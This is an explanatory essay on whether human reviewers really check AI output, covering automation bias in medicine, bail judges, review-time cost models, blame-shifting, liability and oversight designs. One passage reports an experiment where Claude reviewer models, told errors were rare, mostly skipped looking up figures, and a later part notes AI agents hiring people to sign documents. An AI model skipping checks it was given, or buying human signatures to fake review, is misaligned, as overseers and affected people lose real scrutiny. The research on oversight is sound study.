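Medicine allows cleaner tests because a scan or a diagnosis usually has a right answer. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the radiologists saw a suggested grade for each scan and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the system would look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

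Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, these figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real screening software, and no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists with real patients might take more care, though they might also become less watchful if errors were rarer.

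A smaller study did compare the same readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, including some in which the AI had missed a cancer. According to Sánchez, the readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI's prompts. To catch them, readers had to notice something the software had left unmarked, rather than reject a wrong recommendation. A hired reviewer who looks only at what the software flags would miss the same kind of error. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used deliberately difficult cases.

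*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

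Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3% and were right in 76.1% of cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its recommendations had no errors, it got about 62% of the flawed cases right. Most of the planted errors would then not have led to a wrong diagnosis, but some physicians never saw them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

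Bad advice still affected these physicians despite their training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it. It also can't show whether physicians do worse with partly wrong AI advice than with none, because no group worked without AI.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. People therefore defer to human experts too, and an organisation that replaced its AI system with a confident but mistaken specialist could not count on its reviewers to be more critical.

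Some evidence from everyday practice is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of heart recordings that software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. They seem to have caught the rest during their normal work, so their review was far from nominal. Still, missing one in four would be alarming if the software made such errors often.

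Doctors can also err by underusing good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions.

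### Judges who depart from risk scores

Much of the evidence against rubber-stamping comes from American courts, where judges may see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, the court saw the score in only some cases and followed its recommendation in 70% of them.

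*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzed such recommendations and found that they did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct. On balance, the overrides still seem to have prevented some harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the score alone was wrong more often than the judge and would have led to unnecessary cash bail. Signing every recommendation would have made the court's decisions worse, but the court would have done about as well without the software.

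*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports worse results for another group of bail judges. When these judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample included only 62 judges, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it shows that reviewers who override equally often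 can do so for very different reasons, such as relevant evidence or prejudice about strangers.

Judges also show little sign of becoming more deferential over time. In Virginia, a sentencing score influenced judges less as the years went by. But recommendations can still sway a judge in a close case. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

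We can't assume that a freelancer who earns €2 per approval will be as independent as a judge. Judges have high status, hear from the people involved and do not work for the company that supplied the score.

### Specialists who did not copy the chatbot

A hospital trial in China directly tested whether doctors copied an AI system's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients used the chatbot, and for the rest, the specialist's report gave only age and sex. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on average on each AI-written report.

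If the specialists had copied these reports, their notes should have differed from their notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in any part of the notes, including diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans.

The researchers also compared the chatbot's reports with the specialists' notes on the same patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Across history-taking, diagnosis and test orders, the reports and notes disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases. Where they neither agreed nor disagreed, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. The specialists wrote much the same things about patients without the chatbot, when they had no AI report to agree with. This suggests that it would be unfair for an auditor to infer rubber-stamping from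 the 15-second readings and the small number of disagreements.

But the trial does not show that the specialists corrected the chatbot, because the researchers planted no errors in its reports and so could not measure how often the specialists caught them. The chatbot's good suggestions don't seem to have changed the notes either, although 63 of the 111 specialists named the diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. Perhaps seeing their own conclusions confirmed reassured them.

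The specialists also talked to each patient for about three minutes, so they had their own source of information. The publisher's editor has no such source unless someone provides the material behind the article and the time to read it.

### Why an override may not be a correction

A reviewer improves on the AI only if they fix more errors than they introduce. The formula for the override rate adds up two kinds of change: errors that the reviewer catches, *e* × *c*, and correct outputs that the reviewer needlessly changes, (1 − *e*) × *f*. For yes-or-no decisions, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right and changing a right answer always makes it wrong, review helps only if:

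*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

A reviewer can go from helping to harming because the AI has improved. Suppose the AI gets 20% of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors. The reviewer fixes 100 cases, so the review helps overall unless the reviewer also wrongly changes at least 100 of the 800 correct ones (12.5%). If the AI gets only 2% wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 cases, and the review does harm overall if the reviewer wrongly changes more than 10 of the 980 correct ones (about 1%).

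*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

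When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than people alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

One team used the same set-up for several tasks, which makes the difference easy to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
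| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The participants who judged hotel reviews would have scored 73% if they had accepted all the AI's answers. They overrode it often enough to score four percentage points lower, because they replaced more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the better people are at a task, the better they are at judging when to trust the AI.

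*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some mistakes may remain.

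Both analyses are evidence against the idea that people change little of the AI's output. A person who accepted everything would match the AI's accuracy, and on average the participants fell short of the better performer. However, participants in an experiment normally have a limited number of cases and know that researchers are studying them, so they are probably more attentive than someone clicking through a queue at work. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a hired reviewer will change as much.

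The averages do not prove that organisations should remove their reviewers wherever the AI is more accurate, because the experiments did not measure accountability or empathy, which a law may also be meant to secure. But a company that defends its reviewers as a safeguard against errors needs to show that they correct more errors than they introduce.

### Reviewers' own accounts

Evidence from workplaces is more limited. Cigna's figures and the ICO's inquiry into recruitment suggest that some reviewers spend very little time on each case, but do not show how many errors those reviewers missed. Researchers have also asked reviewers how they work.

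*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a May 2026 commentary by Tate and Yang, draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. It describes employees who use generative AI to produce plausible reports on subjects they know little about, then send them to an expert for a "sanity check". Generating a 50-page report can take 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert may need hours to check and rewrite it. Tate and Yang estimate that the reviewer used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now does more than 80%.

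The experts sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. A colleague who takes half an hour to generate a report could produce 16 in an eight-hour day, while an expert who needs four hours to check each one could check only two. The other 14 may go out with an expert's approval and no real review. Tate and Yang also found burnout and high staff turnover. They warn that organisations may replace experts who leave with junior staff who trust the AI more and approve its work faster.

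This is a commentary rather than a formal interview study, so it can't show how common the problem is, and its percentages are rough. It describes reviewers who have the knowledge and authority to reject the work but approve some of it unchecked because their employer increased the output without giving them more time.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise software agents (AI systems that plan and write code largely on their own). One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed a summary of the changes, or read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it.

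Some developers trusted the agents most on work they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and found that "they looked legit", but probably could not have recognised the subtler mistakes. An inspector would still see a complete review by an experienced professional.

The shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. A well-designed test can reveal an error that a tired reader would miss, and a demo prototype needs less scrutiny than software that handles payments. But relying on tests is review in name only if the agent wrote both the code and the tests and nobody examined either.

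Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits in July and August 2025. The researchers did not measure how many faults the developers missed. The developers also gave the agents fairly small tasks, so their methods may work less well for agents that work on a project for hours.

### Conditions for good review

The reviewer's knowledge matters a lot, as the radiologists and the hotel reviews show. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. In the *AutoAnalysis* data, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which should concern companies that buy review by the item. Even a senior reviewer has to know more than the AI about the case at hand, or at least have information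 it lacks.

Reviews cited in van Zyl's *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) found that automation bias was more common under time pressure. But an AI assistant that supplied citations made reviewers both faster and more accurate in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued does not respond. The assistant improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their review time by more than 25%. The reviewers presumably spent less time searching the file and could still check the relevant passage.

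The largest example of good review with less reading is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. An inspector who judged the programme only by how much the radiologists read would have rated it lower, even though screening had improved.

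Review also works better when the reviewer can easily check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to AI as its output became harder to verify independently. A radiologist can directly judge a spot the software has marked, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated illness has to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helped doctors detect cancers but did not significantly help them with difficult written cases, though no trial has tested that explanation.

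Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still not correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first diagnosed rare blood diseases alone, then saw a language model's answer, and finally saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often unchanged or worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and some of the unchanged answers may have been right.

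The evidence on AI explanations conflicts. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. The later result is exploratory, and the AI systems that gave explanations may have differed in other ways. A company therefore can't assume that showing reviewers the reasons for each recommendation will help them catch more errors.

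When an AI is usually right, reviewers do less harm by deferring to it, but they also get less practice at spotting its mistakes. Most experiments avoid this problem by making errors common. In the mammogram study, for example, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. If a system errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who makes 24 careful checks a day, the rate assumed earlier for the publisher's editor, would meet an error about every 42 working days. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether reviewers stay alert for that long.

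## Why a signature is worth paying for, and who takes the blame

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth hiring if a rule gives the signature legal value. The suspicion about hired reviewers assumes that hiring one costs less than meeting the duty avoided. The cost of hiring depends mostly on how long the reviewer spends on each item. The organisation usually decides this, so it helps to work out which length of review would be cheapest for it.

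### The cheapest review time

The model below is only an illustration and uses invented figures. A reviewer earns *w* dollars a minute and spends *t* minutes on each item. The AI gets a share *p* of the items wrong, and each error that the reviewer misses costs the firm *L* dollars, for instance in refunds or lawsuits. The reviewer catches this share of the errors:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and τ, the Greek letter tau, is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one. If τ is 5 minutes, the reviewer catches 63% of the errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. The firm pays the wages and bears the cost of the missed errors:

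cost per item = *wt* + *pL* × e^(−*t*/τ)

An extra minute of review costs *w* in wages and saves roughly (*pL*/τ) × e^(−*t*/τ) in missed errors. The total cost is lowest when the two are equal, which gives (with ln for the natural logarithm):

cheapest review time = τ × ln(*pL* / (*w*τ))

If *pL* is no more than *w*τ, even the first few seconds of review cost more than they save, and the cheapest review time is zero. With τ at 5 minutes and a wage of $1 a minute, that threshold is $5 per item:

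| AI error rate | Cost of a missed error | Expected loss per item without review | Cheapest review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $4 | zero |
| 2% | $5,000 | $100 | about 15 minutes |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 | zero |

The firm that loses $200 per error has no financial reason to check anything. If a rule requires a reviewer anyway, the firm will want the cheapest signature it can get, and three seconds of a reviewer's time costs five cents. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a manager who sincerely thinks the review is a waste of money would set the same pace as one who wants to cheat.

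A more accurate AI system makes nominal review more likely. The firm that loses $5,000 per error has good reason to pay for 15 minutes of checking per item when the AI gets 2% of items wrong, but not when it gets 0.1% wrong. Its customers may not notice the improvement. The older system makes 20 errors in 1,000 items, and the reviewer misses one of them. The newer system makes one error in 1,000 items, which also gets through if nobody reviews them, so the firm keeps the whole benefit of the better AI by spending less on reviewers' wages.

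The review time that costs the firm least also falls to zero if errors are hard to find. If finding an error takes 100 minutes on average, the same firm saves money by skipping the review even when the AI gets one item in 50 wrong.

*L* includes only what the firm loses. Suppose a wrongly denied claim costs a patient $5,000, but the insurer loses only $200 on average because few patients complain. Fifteen minutes of review would then be worth the money to the patient and insurer combined, but the insurer would choose zero minutes. A human-involvement rule could correct this, provided the expected penalty for nominal review exceeds what the insurer saves by it.

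The model leaves out the time needed to repair errors, the correct outputs that reviewers needlessly change, and any purpose of review other than catching errors. It assumes that all errors cost the same and that the reviewer is as alert on the four-hundredth item as on the first. Real catch rates may also follow a different curve, since a reviewer might have to read a whole document before noticing anything wrong.

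The model also assumes that the firm knows its AI's error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses nearly the same model, based on 1940s naval search mathematics, to calculate how much checking is enough to justify stopping. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, a firm would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

A wrong guess about the AI's error rate can be expensive. If the firm that loses $5,000 per error believes the AI gets 0.2% of items wrong when it actually gets 2% wrong, it will pay for about three and a half minutes of review. Per item, it saves $11.50 in wages but loses an extra $45 through missed errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would cost it only about $7 per item. But the firm sees the wage savings immediately and may not discover the errors for years, if ever.

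### Reviewers who believed that errors were rare

Lijo also tested what reviewers do when they underestimate the error rate. The reviewers were AI models, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each had to check the nine financial figures in a one-page brief against three companies' official filings. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure.

Reviewers who knew the true error rate let no wrong figures through. Those who were told it was 3% looked up 7.2 fewer of the nine figures on average, and 29 of the 40 looked up nothing. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of their briefs. Reviewers always corrected the wrong figure when they looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from not looking. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions failed differently, because they had the mammogram in front of them.

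The experiment is weak evidence about human psychology. The reviewers had instructions to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. By that count, a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong, so a reviewer that believed the 3% figure and checked nothing was doing roughly what its instructions implied. A warning to treat the figure as unverified did not help. Of the 40 reviewers that received it, 26 called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

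In another part of the experiment, the review was a waste. The AI system that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts. A reviewer with no information about this record checked every line of 20 drafts and had nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

### Moral crumple zones

A firm can also reduce its own loss from an error by shifting it to someone else. A signature helps because it names a person who was supposed to prevent the error.

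In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled to a car's crumple zone. Instead of protecting the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The pilots lost control after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that plane. Elish argues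 that because the autopilot had worked as its certification required, the pilots were the only part of the system left to call faulty.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber was paying a safety driver to watch over the car, which failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and received probation. This driver did have some control, and had been streaming a television show instead of watching the road. But Uber had created a job that required staying alert while a car drove itself correctly almost all the time.

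Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already spent months studying the causes by the time the public heard of the accidents. She expects operators to be blamed for a system's failure mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

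On that reasoning, a reviewer whose mistakes emerge slowly, one denied claim at a time, should face less public blame than a pilot. The Cigna case fits, since the patients sued the company and none of its doctors. But judges punished lawyers who signed AI-written filings, because court rules make the signer personally responsible. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her account is no basis for predicting who will have to pay.

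*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to medicine. If a chatbot recommends a drug that could harm the patient, people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake, while the company that provides the chatbot disclaims responsibility.

### How people divide the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blame moves to the human. Participants imagined that a two-member lending team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with nothing to show which member was at fault. In four studies with 296 to 602 participants each, people held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being the human themselves. Apparently, they held the human more responsible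 because they thought the AI had less freedom to decide.

The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the human in the story was an equal teammate, not a reviewer with the final say. A reviewer might attract more blame for having that authority, or less if people knew the reviewer had three seconds per case.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accident or loss. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI itself. After the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, jurors moved part of its share to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method. The company that deployed the AI therefore did not always absorb the AI's share, although the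 experiment did not include a hired reviewer.

Suppose a jury finds a company 60% at fault for a $100,000 injury and a freelance reviewer with no savings 40% at fault. Under proportionate liability, each pays only their own share, so the victim collects $60,000 from the company and probably nothing from the freelancer. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the company. Having a freelancer to blame therefore saves the company $40,000 under proportionate liability and reduces its reason to pay for a longer review. An employee would protect the company less, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work.

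Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They report that a 2026 Colorado law on AI-influenced decisions instead divides fault in discrimination cases between developers and deployers, according to what each did wrong.

### Green's argument, step by step

Human oversight rules may do harm even if nobody plans to use the reviewer as a scapegoat. The argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* has five steps:

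1. Lawmakers let government agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The algorithms' errors and biases therefore remain.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes the algorithms seem safe enough to adopt.
5. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

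The first step is well supported. The 2022 version of the article covers 41 policy documents, and some of them allow the use of an algorithm only if a human is involved. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases but requires meaningful human review of any high-impact decision.

The second step is true of many reviewers, but not all. A minority of bail judges outperformed the algorithm, and physicians probably caught most of the errors researchers planted in a chatbot's advice. The third step is only half true if reviewers catch half of the errors.

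The fourth step is the hardest to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without the oversight rule. If a city would have bought the software anyway, a weak reviewer is probably better than none. But residents are worse off if the promise of that reviewer persuaded the city council to accept software it would otherwise have rejected. Green infers this effect from the wording of the policies and the research on reviewers, but does not compare places with and without such rules.

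Evidence for the fifth step is mixed. Blame fell on the safety driver in Arizona, but at Cigna it fell mainly on the company.

### When a liable signer has a reason to check

Supporters of human review can reply that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. This is plausible, and applying the cost model to the reviewer illustrates why. A freelancer receives a fixed fee per item and could earn $1 a minute elsewhere. If the freelancer has no liability for errors, the best choice financially is to approve everything immediately. If each missed error costs the freelancer $1,000 and the AI gets 2% of items wrong, it becomes worthwhile to check each item for about seven minutes, which catches 75% of the errors.

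This works only if the freelancer controls the pace. At 72 seconds per item, the speed of the publisher's editor, a reviewer would catch about 21% of the errors. About six errors would get through in a day's 400 items, and they would cost the reviewer about $6,300 against wages of $480. A careful person would turn that job down. The company would be left with people who misjudge the risk, expect nobody to trace the errors to them, or have no money for anyone to claim. Making reviewers liable without giving them enough time could therefore lower the quality of review.

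The fee also has to be at least $12 per item, because seven minutes of work costs $7 and the errors that still get through cost the freelancer another $5 on average. A company that pays 75 cents per signature cannot expect the freelancer to take the risk seriously.

Companies can also promise to pay any damages on the reviewer's behalf, an arrangement called indemnity. Full indemnity removes the reviewer's financial reason to check, but without indemnity, good reviewers may refuse to sign. A company could cover honest mistakes and exclude approvals of items the reviewer never opened. Professional discipline is harder to pass on, because a company can pay a doctor's legal bills but cannot give back a lost licence.

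Finally, the reviewer must be able to say no without being punished for it. Htin writes that social workers who use predictive software in child welfare are blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Someone in that position has a strong incentive to choose whichever decision is easier to defend, even if the other is better for the child.

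In many workplaces, the company controls the pace, the pay and the consequences of refusing, so it is usually a better target for liability than the worker. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that it requires the provider and the deployer to make oversight effective.

American negligence law has a test that resembles the cost model. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the insurer example, wrong denials cost patients $5,000 but cost the insurer only $200. The first minute of review costs $1 and prevents about $18 of harm to patients, so skipping it looks negligent under the formula, even though it saves the insurer money. A credible threat of lawsuits would bring the insurer's calculation closer to the patients'.

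The formula works less well if nobody can check the output. Some medical AI systems find patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. Htin points out that the burden of verifying such a result is practically infinite, so a court might find that nobody was negligent. Blaming the doctor who signed would be unfair, but if nobody is liable, the patient gets no compensation. Htin would therefore presume that the developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Htin would also treat deployers as negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do.

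### When an AI agent does the hiring

The person who signs may have been hired by an AI agent. RentAHuman, a website that attracted wide attention in 2026, lets AI agents search for people, give them tasks and pay them. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the advertised uses include signing documents, running errands and collecting parcels.

The market seems much smaller than the publicity suggests. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary from July, reports that the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. But *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found only 779 relevant task listings in a snapshot from the end of May. The platforms labelled 676 of them as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots, and more than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. Two rival websites were almost empty. *From Language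 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an earlier count that attributed 99 of 303 tasks to software channels, but people can also post through software. Neither count shows how often anyone has signed a document for an AI agent.

It is unsettled who would be responsible for such a signature. An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so it is unclear whether the worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform (JURIST). If the task turns out to be part of a crime, the worker's liability probably depends on what they knew, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). A worker who signs a statement that they reviewed a report they never opened knows the statement is false, whoever hired them, but a worker given an unexplained form to sign may have no idea that a company will present it as proof of human review.

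Krook would hold both users and hired people responsible, sometimes without proof of intent if the risk was common knowledge. This could create another moral crumple zone for hired signers. They can decline a task, but they may know nothing about the AI system or the document's purpose, and a small fee will not cover the time needed to find out. The account holder, by contrast, can decide in advance whether the agent may buy signatures.

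## Designs that make human review real and checkable

An organisation decides when its reviewers see the AI's answer, how many cases they get, what else they can look at and what happens to them if they reject the answer. These choices all affect how many errors the reviewers catch, and most leave evidence that an inspector can examine. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes many of the known remedies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a means of overriding the system, the relevant information, real freedom to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so a company cannot rely on it as proof of compliance.

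Gaube and colleagues turn similar conditions into a form for organisations to fill in. Organisations state who monitors the system, which signals reach them, what they may do about a problem and how they record their decisions. The form also separates three jobs: correcting individual outputs, looking for patterns over days or weeks, and enforcing laws and contracts. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that the system's two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other. They also tried the form on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These trials tested whether people could use the form, not whether it reduced harm. A company could also fill in the form and then ignore it, so an inspector needs evidence from the work itself.

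### Answering before the AI does

A system can hide its recommendation until the reviewer has read the case and recorded a decision. The reviewer then can't simply copy the AI, and the log records every case where the two initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines over-reliance as switching from a correct initial answer to the AI's wrong one. Suppose an auditor finds 30 cases where the reviewer was initially right and the AI was wrong. If the reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 24 of them, the review prevented only six errors, and the other 24 happened because the reviewer deferred to the AI, not because the reviewer didn't know the answer.

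Some evidence suggests that a firm first opinion makes people harder to sway. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's conflicting answer. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. It also doesn't show that making people answer first gives them confidence, or that the confident people were right to keep their answers. The physicians who diagnosed rare blood diseases before seeing a language model's answer often failed to improve afterwards.

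A reviewer can defeat the design by entering "reject" every time and then switching to whatever the AI recommends. An inspector can spot this, because the first answers won't vary with the facts of the case. An inspector would find it harder to spot a reviewer who puts the case into a different chatbot and types in its answer.

The main drawback of having people do the task before they see the AI's output is that they have to do all of it, which removes much of the saving from automation. The EDPS suggests this method for non-urgent decisions. It also suits yes-or-no decisions better than written drafts, since an editor can't sensibly write an article before reading the AI's version. The editor could instead use the source documents to list the figures and names the article must get right. Engineers in responsible charge go further, because they direct the work from the start.

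### Enough time and something to check against

A minimum review time makes a nominal signature more expensive. In the cost model above, three seconds of a reviewer's time cost five cents. With a five-minute minimum, the firm pays $5 whether or not the reviewer reads the case, so it no longer saves money by hiring someone who doesn't. But the reviewer can still open the case and look at a phone for five minutes, and the minimum wastes time on easy cases, such as the nurse's message about a normal blood count. The EDPS notes that the time needed depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

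A maximum caseload avoids this problem because reviewers can spend ten seconds on one case and half an hour on another. The publisher with 400 articles a day might pretend to comply by listing staff who never review anything, but payroll records and login data would expose that fairly quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. If reviewers have too little time, the organisation should stop asking for approvals and let the system act within preset limits. One advantage is that this makes clear that nobody is reviewing the individual outputs.

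Poland's public employment service is an example of human review without enough time. Between 2014 and 2019, its software sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. A caseload limit alone would not have fixed these problems, and the case does not show how much of the failure came from lack of time.

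Reviewers also need the source material behind the output. In one part of his experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo limited how many figures they could look up in the companies' filings. They caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used 25 defective briefs at each level and did not test people. But a human editor faces the same difficulty, since last year's revenue figure looks as plausible as this year's until someone checks the accounts.

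Reviewers need to know what to look for, as well as access. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed the defects.

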